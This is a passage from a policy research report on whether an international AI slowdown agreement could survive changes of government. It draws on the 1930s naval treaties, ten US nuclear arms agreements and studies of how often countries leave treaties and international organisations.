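Some historians give more weight to causes outside Japan. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's volume, Ernest May argues that the international settlements of the 1920s all depended on the American economy and fell apart when it failed. In a chapter of the same volume, Thomas Buckley blames American negotiators for pursuing technical ratios and neglecting political goals. Dingman thinks British and American leaders share the blame for the breakdown in 1936, because they no longer considered the limits essential and sent less senior delegates than in 1930.

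Stephen Pelz, whose 1974 history Dingman cites, held that the naval race leading to Pearl Harbor began when that conference failed. This is compatible with Asada's view that the limits were fragile because of opposition that built up inside the Japanese navy after 1922.

The most serious rival explanation is Japan's seizure of Manchuria. A review in The Naval Review summarises newer essays in which Grant Rhode treats Japanese aggression in China as one of the main causes of tension between the powers, while Peter Mauch stresses the victory of the navy's anti-treaty faction. American officials treated Japan's actions in China and its exit from the naval treaty as separate matters. One wrote in a December 1934 telegram, published by the U.S. State Department, that Japan had a legal right to end the naval treaty but had acted illegally in violating the Nine-Power Treaty on China.

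The invasion probably made Britain and the United States less willing to offer Japan better terms. It does not explain why Japan's navy wanted to leave, because the navy had declared its aim fourteen months earlier. The invasion was also a result of the same breakdown, in which officers defied the cabinet and went unpunished.

New technology gave the treaty's opponents better arguments. The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, so navies competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. A Japanese staff study in 1929 warned that the ships' long range would link America's scattered Pacific bases and erode Japan's advantage of distance. Kato Kanji decided that even 70% of American strength was no longer enough. But negotiators could still respond to a new type of ship, as they did in 1930 by capping cruisers.

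Japan's official reason for leaving was resentment of the ratio. In the note that accompanied Japan's notice, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador asked for the "discontinuance of the ratio system". But many officers had resented the ratio since 1922, and Japan had still signed another treaty. Strategic rivalry with the United States was just as old, and the navy committee of 1928 had thought relations were improving.

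By the mid-1930s Osumi had removed the navy's moderates from power, and Japan would accept a narrower range of terms. Its delegates had been willing to settle for about 65% in 1927 and had accepted almost 70% in 1930, but now Japan asked for 100%. In Putnam's terms, its win-set no longer overlapped with those of the other two countries. Domestic breakdown therefore seems the best explanation of why Japan left at the first lawful opportunity. A more moderate government might still have failed to agree on a new ratio, and one case is not enough to tell.

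### What carries over to an AI agreement

Japan changed prime minister ten times, not counting acting ones, between the treaty's entry into force and Japan's notice of withdrawal. None of those changes was enough by itself to end the treaty, and the prime minister in office when Japan gave notice had helped save the successor treaty in 1930. The decisive change was in the navy ministry, so anyone watching only the prime minister's office would have missed it.

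The first date on which Japan could leave the treaty gave Kato Kanji's faction a target, but it also kept Japan formally bound through an invasion, several assassinations and an attempted coup. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave an early withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement, provided that no outsider could catch up with the members. The naval record gives that advice some support, though Japan had no need to break the treaty because it could wait until it was allowed to leave.

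Opponents of AI limits also use this case. The treaty bound Japan until the end of 1936 and then released everyone at the same time, but *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, presents Japan as having left in 1934 and built without restriction while its former partners were still constrained. Secretary of State Cordell Hull stressed the treaty's timing in the *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, noting that governments had two years to consider what to do. Earlier in 1934, Congress had approved more than a hundred new ships.

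Two years' notice was useful because a battleship took about four years to build. Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937 and completed it in December 1941. An AI developer that already had the chips could begin a forbidden training run much sooner.

R Street's further objection, that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, is too strong. Scher and colleagues propose counting chips and training operations, and large data centers are about as hard to hide as shipyards. The count would mean less each year, though, as algorithms improved. Accurate counting would not have saved the naval treaties. Finke notes that some parties broke the limits in spirit or outright, but the treaties ended through a lawful notice, not because anyone discovered secret ships.

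Governments paid for warships, so finance ministers in all three countries had a reason to defend the naval limits. AI, by contrast, earns revenue for companies and attracts private investment, and a slowdown would reduce both countries' tax income and growth. An AI agreement would therefore lack the support of finance ministers, who were among the strongest defenders of the naval treaties.

The MIRI draft would create opponents much as the naval cuts did, because it would end the current work of many AI researchers. These researchers do not command fleets or have the right, as Kato Kanji did, to advise a head of state over the cabinet's objections. Military and intelligence services that had come to depend on advanced AI would have power closer to his, and a government would need their cooperation to carry out the agreement.

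## Which nuclear agreements fell after a change of government, and which survived one?

A struggle inside one navy ended the naval limits. Nuclear agreements allow a wider comparison, because the United States has made many since 1963 and most have faced several changes of leader. The same questions apply to each: what the parties agreed and in what legal form, who later came to power, what reason a government gave for leaving, what else had changed by then, and what the other side did next.

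The ten agreements compared here are all famous, most of them because they ended badly, and agreements that succeeded quietly are easy to overlook. The United States also took part in all ten. Because the sample is not random, it can show how a new government brings an agreement down, but not how often this happens.

### Deals that a new president ended

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that neither side would dare to strike first if it could not block a counterattack. The treaty had no end date, and the five presidents after Nixon kept it. The sixth, George W. Bush, had campaigned for missile defences and gave notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001, less than eleven months after taking office.

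In its withdrawal note, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States gave two main grounds for leaving. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and other states and "non-state entities" were seeking weapons of mass destruction, in some cases with long-range missiles to carry them. But the Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier, and Bill Clinton had continued to treat the treaty as binding. Bush also cited the attacks of September 11, 2001 in his speech, but missile defences could not have stopped the airliners used in them.

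Support for missile defence had been growing before Bush, however. In 1999 the Senate voted 97–3 for a national policy of deploying a defence as soon as the technology allowed, and Clinton signed the bill. Clinton wanted Russia to agree to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in 2000 he left the decision on deployment to his successor. Some conflict over the treaty was coming anyway, but the election probably led the United States to leave outright rather than keep bargaining.

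In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake but no threat to Russia, which could already penetrate missile defences. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force. Russia's larger response came in 2018, nine years after Bush left office, when Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

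The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was a looser bargain. North Korea would shut down its plutonium facilities in return for 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to producing material for bombs (Congressional Research Service, 2003). An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would deliver the oil and the reactors. Washington treated the deal as a political commitment with no force in domestic or international law.

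Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won both houses of Congress. Clinton then had to find money for the oil each year as its cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The reactors fell years behind schedule. Bush distrusted the arrangement, and in January 2002 he named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil".

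In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, which can be used instead of plutonium to make a bomb. They said the North Koreans admitted to it. North Korea first denied having said so and then confirmed the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. KEDO stopped the oil shipments from December and would resume them only if North Korea moved to dismantle the programme completely (Kerr, 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*). North Korea announced that it would restart its reactors, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, declared that it was leaving the NPT. By April it was claiming to have nuclear weapons and to have almost finished extracting plutonium from 8,000 spent fuel rods (Congressional Research Service, 2003). It tested a bomb in 2006.

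North Korea had started the uranium work while Clinton was still president, so any successor would have faced a breach, but the change of government affected the response. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoirs that the uranium intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework. A government that valued the freeze on plutonium might have kept it in place while disputing the uranium work. North Korea's first bombs used plutonium from the plants that the deal had shut.

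A change of government is the strongest explanation for the fall of the July 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted wider inspections and strict limits on enrichment, and six world powers eased sanctions. Barack Obama's administration treated the deal as a non-binding political commitment, which a president could leave without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* notes an argument that a UN Security Council resolution had made parts of it binding. In March 2015, before negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal with the stroke of a pen.

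Donald Trump promised to leave the Iran nuclear deal and did so on May 8, 2018. His administration had certified that Iran was keeping its commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its officials objected that sanctions relief gave Iran money for "malign activities" in the region and that the deal did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles. Trump also complained that the main limits would expire. These were serious objections, and some Democrats had shared them in 2015, but they were not evidence that Iran had cheated.

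Trump kept the deal for more than fifteen months before leaving it. In that time he replaced his secretary of state and national security adviser, who had urged him to stay in the deal, with Mike Pompeo and Bolton, who opposed it. As in the Japanese navy, officials below the top were replaced before the country left the agreement.

International inspectors kept confirming Iran's compliance until May 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. European governments tried to preserve the trade that Iran had been promised, but foreign companies were already leaving to avoid American sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits step by step. Joe Biden had pledged in 2020 to rejoin if Iran complied again, and the United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* lists eight rounds of talks from April 2021 to March 2022. Iran's own election interrupted the talks after the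 sixth round in June 2021. Its negotiators waited for President Ebrahim Raisi to take office and did not return until the end of November. They also wanted a guarantee that no later American president would withdraw, which Biden had no power to give.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% by June 13, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The deal's limit was 3.67%. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, the United States joined in, and another war started on February 28, 2026. In November 2026, the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its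 report says* (2026). AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran told the agency talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat.

### Treaties stuck in the Senate

Two treaties failed in the Senate while the president who signed each was still in office, but the United States largely observed their limits for years.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It allowed each country 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, a limit that would later fall to 2,250. Carter was already struggling to find the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify it when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and in January 1980 he asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Ronald Reagan, who beat him that November, had called it "fatally flawed".

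As president, however, Reagan announced in 1982 that he would not undercut the limits as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The Soviet Union could have added warheads to its larger missiles faster than the United States could add them to its own. Reagan gave up the limits in May 1986, citing Soviet violations that Moscow denied. The treaty would already have expired at the end of 1985. The United States had observed an unratified treaty for almost seven years, more than twice as long as it stayed in the Iran deal.

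The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. President Clinton signed it, but Republican leaders held it in the Senate for two years without hearings and then scheduled a vote at a few days' notice. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but on October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48, with only four Republicans in favor. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing.

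The United States had stopped explosive testing in 1992, and no president resumed it in the quarter-century after the vote, including Bush, who opposed the treaty. The weapons laboratories had received billions of dollars for simulations and experiments to replace testing. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and cancelled its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

### Accusations of cheating, and a treaty that ran out

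Trump also withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but a dispute over compliance predated him. The 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In 2014, Obama's administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia later deployed. NATO's members endorsed the accusation in December 2018. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and countered that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

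The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which ended that August. Sixteen days later the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania, which Russia took as confirmation of its complaint that the Romanian launchers could fire such missiles. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty denied the United States. A Democratic president might have stayed longer and pressed Russia harder, but would have faced the same Russian violation.

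The 1992 Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The Trump administration withdrew the United States in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and along its border with Georgia. Russia pointed to American restrictions on flights over Hawaii. Several European allies agreed that Russia was breaking the rules but wanted to stay, because the flights gave them images they could not get from satellites of their own. As a candidate, Biden had called the exit short-sighted, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia it would not return, citing continuing Russian violations. Russia left that December.

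A change of president once saved New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each from 2011. Trump's first administration had declined a simple extension because it wanted a deal covering more weapons and, eventually, China. Biden agreed to the full five-year extension within two weeks of taking office, two days before the treaty would have expired.

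Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war on Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) blames unsatisfactory implementation of the treaty, and Putin had also accused the United States of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The United States had found Russia in breach for refusing inspections, while Russia said that sanctions and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but American officials reported in 2024 that it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Putin had been in power throughout, so a change of government in Moscow cannot explain the suspension.

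New START permitted only one extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its central limits informally for another year, though without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Democrats in Congress had introduced resolutions urging talks with Russia, so another president might have accepted Putin's offer, which would have kept the limits in place for another year.

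American officials argue that a treaty with Russia alone is no longer enough now that there are several nuclear rivals. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). This gap gives Beijing little reason to accept limits. When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

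### Outliving Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Soviet Union

Of the ten agreements, the Partial Test Ban Treaty had the hardest start. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three leaders who made the treaty were gone within fifteen months. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan resigned in October 1963, John F. Kennedy was assassinated in November, and Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. Their successors kept the treaty, and it remains in force.

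The treaty survived partly because it took little away from the people best placed to wreck it. Weapons designers could still test underground. Before the Senate voted, the American military chiefs had insisted on an ambitious underground programme and on readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and Kennedy agreed. Radioactive fallout had worried parents across the country, so a new president had little to gain from resuming the tests that caused it. Checking compliance also didn't require inspectors, because each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

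The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) survived the collapse of one of its two signatories. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, agreeing that each country would cut to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Five months later the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, all four took on the Soviet obligations, and all but Russia promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons.

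Ukraine, which had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its soil, nearly stopped START I. In November 1993 its parliament approved the treaty with conditions that would have let Ukraine keep more than half of them. Two months later Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin offered fuel for Ukraine's power stations and assurances about its security, and the parliament dropped the conditions. A new Ukrainian president took office in July 1994 and kept to the agreement. The treaty entered into force that December, and the United States and Russia completed the cuts on time in 2001. It lasted its full fifteen-year term and was later replaced by New START. Its success depended on Ukraine accepting the security assurances, which Russia broke in 2014 when it seized Crimea.

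### What kept some agreements alive

| Agreement | Form in US law | Change at home | Reason given for ending or rejecting it | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Ratified treaty | All three leaders gone by 1964 | Still in force | Kept it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Ratified treaty | Clinton to Bush | New missile threats; Soviet Union gone | Dropped START II; later built new weapons |
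| SALT II, 1979 | Never ratified | Carter to Reagan | Afghanistan, then alleged violations | Largely observed it until 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ratified treaty | Obama to Trump | Banned Russian missile; China outside | Denied the breach; also left |
| START I, 1991 | Ratified treaty | Soviet Union dissolved | Ran its full term | Four successor states took it on |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Ratified treaty | Obama to Trump | Russian limits on flights | Left a year later |
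| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Political commitment | Clinton to Bush | Secret uranium programme | Restarted reactors; left the NPT |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Rejected by Senate | None | Doubts over detection and reliability | Ratified, then reversed in 2023 |
| New START, 2010 | Ratified treaty | Biden to Trump | Expired; US wanted a wider deal | Offered a one-year freeze |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Obama to Trump | Expiring limits, missiles, regional conduct | Complied for a year, then enriched |

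Ratified treaties survived changes of president more often than political commitments did. The six treaties in the table went through a combined 30 changes of president after entering into force, and in three cases the new president withdrew. Both political commitments ended under the first new president to inherit them. The count is only a rough guide, because the Partial Test Ban accounts for twelve of the 30 changes and Trump made two of the three withdrawals.

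A deal's legal form also partly reflects the domestic opposition to it. Presidents choose political commitments when they cannot find 67 senators to approve a treaty, which usually means that the other party already opposes the deal and may soon be in charge of it. Trump would still have opposed the Iran deal if it had been ratified. A version that two thirds of the Senate could support would have been different, probably stricter on Iran, and Iran might have refused it.

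A clearer difference is what a new leader had to do to keep the agreement going. Under the Partial Test Ban, Lyndon Johnson only had to refrain from the tests it banned. The Iran deal required the president to sign new sanctions waivers every few months, and Trump announced his exit four days before one of those deadlines. The Agreed Framework needed new funding from Congress every year. START I was an exception. It required years of inspections and dismantling, but the American military wanted the Soviet missiles gone and Congress paid much of the cost of destroying them. A slowdown agreement would need constant inspections and, under Plan A, regular joint decisions to raise the ceiling, so a hostile president could do great damage simply by not acting.

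Agreements also lasted when powerful people at home had a stake in them. The laboratories kept their underground tests and later their simulation budgets, and Ukraine got reactor fuel. Most American companies were still barred from trading with Iran, so few had anything to lose when that deal ended. Boeing, which had agreed to sell Iran airliners, was an exception.

New presidents left nuclear agreements most easily when the other side could not quickly retaliate. Reagan denounced SALT II but stayed within its limits because the Soviet Union could have raced to build more weapons. Bush left the ABM Treaty when Russia was weak, and Russia's main response came long after his presidency. If the pattern holds for AI, a US president would find it easier to leave an agreement if American companies were far ahead than if Chinese companies could resume development on equal terms. Letting China catch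 up, as Plan A would, might therefore make an agreement more durable once it existed.

Presidents have used countries outside an agreement as an argument for leaving it. Bush cited smaller missile powers in 2001, and Trump's officials cited China in 2019. The Partial Test Ban survived even though China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere two days after Khrushchev's fall and France tested there until 1974. It held because its members could still improve their own weapons underground. The MIRI draft would leave its members no comparable way to keep advancing, so it depends much more on stopping outsiders.

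Abandoned agreements have been hard to restore. Presidents withdrew from the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, Open Skies and the Iran deal, and Bush let the Agreed Framework collapse. No later president restored any of the five, although Biden spent almost a year and a half trying to revive the Iran deal.

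## How often do countries leave agreements because new leaders take over?

If every treaty counts equally, countries very rarely leave agreements because new leaders take over. Governments seldom leave the agreements they join, and most new leaders keep their predecessors' commitments. But researchers have mostly counted agreements that require far less of a government than an AI slowdown agreement would, so this low rate could be badly misleading for AI.

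### Counting exits

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) used records from the United Nations and other treaty offices to find that governments left multilateral treaties (those with several parties) 1,547 times between 1945 and 2004, and ratified them 32,021 times. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, exits equaled 0.5–1.3% of all ratifications made up to then, or roughly one to three per thousand each year. If the United States and China each left at that rate, an agreement between them would have a 2–5% chance of losing one of them within ten years. The AI Futures Project's 48% is far higher, but it covers failures of every kind.

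Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had ever lost a member. The share was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the war. Older treaties have had more time to lose members, but Helfer also suspects that treaties may become outdated.

Some of the 1,547 exits meant little. Foreign ministries occasionally clear out obsolete treaties, and some labour and shipping conventions drop a member automatically when it ratifies a newer version. But the count is also too low for present purposes, because Helfer left out threats to leave, exit notices that governments cancelled before they took effect, and treaties between two countries, which governments end much more often. That last omission matters because a slowdown agreement could well begin as a deal between Washington and Beijing. The records also don't include who had just come to power in the country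 that left, so they can't be used to count the exits a new leader caused.

### Whose support the new leader needs

The political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes, with several co-authors, have studied new leaders directly, looking for cases in which the new leader relies on different social groups for support from the old one. Bill Clinton's succession of George H. W. Bush is an example, but Bush's succession of Ronald Reagan is not, because the same party and broadly the same supporters stayed in power.

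Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, applied this distinction to alliances between two countries from 1919 to 2001. They found that a change in the leader's supporting coalition made non-democracies more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end, but had no effect in democracies.

Democracies seem to have steadier foreign policies than non-democracies even when no treaty binds them. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) examines voting in the UN General Assembly, where a new government can change sides without breaking a promise. Votes shifted when the coalition supporting the leader changed, especially in non-democracies.

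Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, compared four areas of policy. Democracies were steadier than non-democracies in alliances, UN votes and economic sanctions. In trade, a new coalition made policy change more likely in both. Leeds and Mattes attribute the general pattern to how democracies choose leaders and make policy, which gives new leaders less reason and less opportunity to change course.

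This offers little reassurance about the United States, because a president can end most international agreements alone, so one of the constraints in that explanation is missing. A slowdown agreement would also resemble trade policy more than an alliance. Limits on AI would affect profits and jobs every year, as tariffs do, whereas an alliance has little effect on most voters until there is a war. If trade is the better comparison, being a democracy gives the United States no advantage. China looks less reliable under the alliance result, though a handover inside the Communist Party might not count as a change of coalition.

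The associations these studies find may not be causal, because a war or a depression can both bring in a new coalition and end an alliance. The alliance data also stop in 2001, before the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal and the INF Treaty.

Wartime alliances are a harder test, because keeping the promise can mean losing lives. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) studied alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944. States were more likely to break a commitment if their power or policymaking process had changed since they made it. Non-democracies broke more commitments than other states, and so did major powers, which today include the United States and China. Leeds argues that this is because reneging has milder consequences for them.

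Researchers disagree about how often allies keep their wartime promises. Leeds and two co-authors calculated in 2000 that allies had kept about three quarters of them in the same period. In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 and put the figure at about half. By either estimate, governments break demanding promises far more often than they formally leave treaties.

### Do nationalists and populists leave more often?

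In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) searched news reports and archives for every withdrawal from an international organisation between 1914 and 2022. They found 387, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. Using statistical tests and case studies, they found that a country was more likely to leave if its policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or if its power was declining relative to theirs. Populism and nationalism contributed to some exits but did not explain the general pattern, and many populist and nationalist governments never withdrew from any organisation.

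The two researchers' first article, published in 2019, studied about 200 withdrawals since 1945 and also found that nationalism was not an important driver. Choi found in 2022 that it was. The disagreement is hard to settle because nationalist governments are common and exits are rare, so a statistical model could easily find no average effect even if a few nationalist leaders withdrew from many agreements.

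The United States, for example, left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left again under Trump, returned under Biden and is due to leave for a third time on December 31, 2026. In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies at once. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the list includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal organisations the United States belongs to, and none of the most powerful ones. Trump did not propose to leave the World Bank or the UN itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council.

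Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's result on declining power is worrying for Plan A. They reason that a declining country expects its bargaining position to get worse, so it has a reason to act now, while a rising country can wait. Under Plan A, the declining country would be the United States. The nuclear record points the other way, since presidents hesitated to leave agreements when the other side could retaliate quickly. Both could be true, because a president might be tempted to leave while the American lead was shrinking and then lose interest once it was gone. In that case, the middle years of the agreement would be the most dangerous.

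A withdrawal usually does not lead other countries to leave unless the departing country is economically or politically powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, also find that organisations usually survive a withdrawal but die sooner when founding members leave. The United States and China would be the founders and most powerful members of a slowdown agreement.

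### Threats and returns

By one calculation that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave an international organisation. Often the threat is a way of bargaining. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail, and dropped the threat after winning lower costs for the United States. The same approach would be riskier with an AI slowdown agreement. Other postal services lose nothing by waiting to see whether a threat is serious, but a government that hears a threat to leave a slowdown agreement has a reason to start preparing its own data centers, which could make the agreement collapse even if the threat was a bluff.

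About half of the countries that leave an organisation later return, often after politics at home has changed. Sukarno took Indonesia out of the United Nations in January 1965, and it returned in September 1966, after General Suharto had taken power. According to Helfer, the UN treated the episode as a pause in participation. New leaders can therefore bring a country back into an agreement as well as take it out. But the United States spent almost two decades outside UNESCO before its first return. UNESCO could continue its work in the meantime, whereas a country that spent even two years outside a slowdown agreement could train models that the agreement was meant to prevent.

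### What a count of exits misses

A government can seriously damage an agreement without leaving it. The United States has stayed in the World Trade Organization while blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body, and it has paid UN dues late or not at all. A count of exits would include the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty but not the missile that NATO accused Russia of deploying in violation of it.

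Recent research on populists has moved towards this quieter behaviour. *Beyond Exit* (2024), in *International Affairs*, acknowledges that a few populist governments have left international institutions but distinguishes four types of disengagement because counting exits alone would be too crude. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Global Governance under Populism*, collected data on the scientific information that governments give to international organisations. Populist leaders provided less of it, and it was less accurate. Carnegie and colleagues attribute this to populists' distrust of elites and attachment to national sovereignty.

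A slowdown agreement would need this kind of information most. Inspectors can check the declared number of chips in a data center, but they also rely on governments to report new factories, unusual purchases and suspicious research. A populist government could remain a member in good standing while reporting less each year. But not all populists behave this way. In *Neoclassical realist theory of populist foreign policy*, Meibauer (2025) notes recent findings that some populist governments are quite willing to compromise internationally, which earlier scholars had not expected.

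### Why the low rate may not apply to AI

Governments tend to sign treaties they expect to keep. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance often means only that a treaty requires little beyond what its members would have done anyway. A new leader has little reason to leave such a treaty, so thousands of undemanding agreements lower the average exit rate. MIRI's draft and Plan A would both require governments to restrain a profitable industry and admit foreign inspectors, which few treaties in these datasets do.

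The dataset on international organisations excludes the closest precedents. It counts an organisation only if it has at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Good Authority, a political science website, notes that the data therefore omit treaties without a permanent headquarters, such as New START. Averages over 198 countries are also not very informative about the two that matter most for AI. The *ExitUS Dataset*, which covers American withdrawals of support from international institutions between 1945 and 2024, was created in response to a complaint that scholars still had no systematic record of the most powerful state's withdrawals.

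Finke's survey of agreements comparable to an AI treaty covers only eight, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. Four of the eight have lost a party. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and the United States left the ABM Treaty once and the Paris climate agreement twice. That is half of Finke's list, compared with 3.5% of the treaties in Helfer's count. Finke chose treaties that deal with large shared dangers rather than a random sample, so half is not a reliable rate either. Still, the gap is large enough that the 2–5% figure looks much too low for a slowdown agreement.

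None of these studies estimates how often a new leader ends a demanding security agreement. The American nuclear agreements allow a rough estimate if each change of president is sorted the way Leeds and Mattes suggest. The six ratified treaties went through a combined 30 changes of president, 24 between parties and six within the same party. All three withdrawals followed a change of party.

| Agreements counted | Ended after a change of party | Risk over one such change | Risk over two |
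|---|---|---|---|
| Six ratified treaties | 3 of 24 | 13% | 23% |
| The six, plus the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal | 5 of 26 | 19% | 35% |
| The same, without the Partial Test Ban | 5 of 17 | 29% | 50% |

There is a case for applying each row to a slowdown agreement. The agreement might be ratified, which favours the top row. But it might instead be a political commitment, and unlike the Partial Test Ban, it would need constant work from each new government, so the bottom row may be the closest match. The last column assumes that the White House changes party in both 2032 and 2036.

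All these figures probably overstate how often a new leader was the cause, because the sample leans towards agreements that ended badly, and in three of the five endings Washington was also accusing the other side of cheating. But they cover only American decisions, and a slowdown agreement could also fail because of decisions in Beijing. The bottom row is close to the 28% per election that the AI Futures Project's 48% would imply if elections were the only threat to the deal. The evidence does not allow much more precision, since one more withdrawal after a change of party would raise the risk in each row by three or four percentage points.

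## Has party conflict made the United States a less reliable partner on AI?

All three American withdrawals from ratified arms-control treaties came after the White House changed party, and AI policy has already shifted in a similar way. Within five months of taking office in January 2025, the Trump administration dropped much of the Biden administration's AI policy. It changed its AI policy again in 2026 without a change of party, so party conflict explains only part of the American record. Democrats and Republicans have not yet taken opposite sides on AI as they did on the Iran deal.

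### Why divided parties make weaker promises

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 2017 that polarization makes it harder to win support from both parties for risky steps such as treaties, according to a summary by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. He also argued that it makes promises to allies and adversaries less convincing, because policy can swing dramatically when a new party takes office. A 2018 essay in Foreign Affairs adds that presidents respond by making executive agreements instead of treaties, which makes their promises even easier to reverse.

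The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested parts of this argument in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (2022), using an October 2018 survey of about 2,000 British adults. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. Reading about the policy disagreement made people 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable future partner, but did not significantly change their belief that America would defend Britain. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any answer.

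These effects are small, and results from British voters may not apply to Chinese officials. Myrick expects larger effects in countries with weaker ties to the United States. The pattern is still discouraging for a slowdown agreement because it would be a new commitment, the kind that polarization made respondents doubt.

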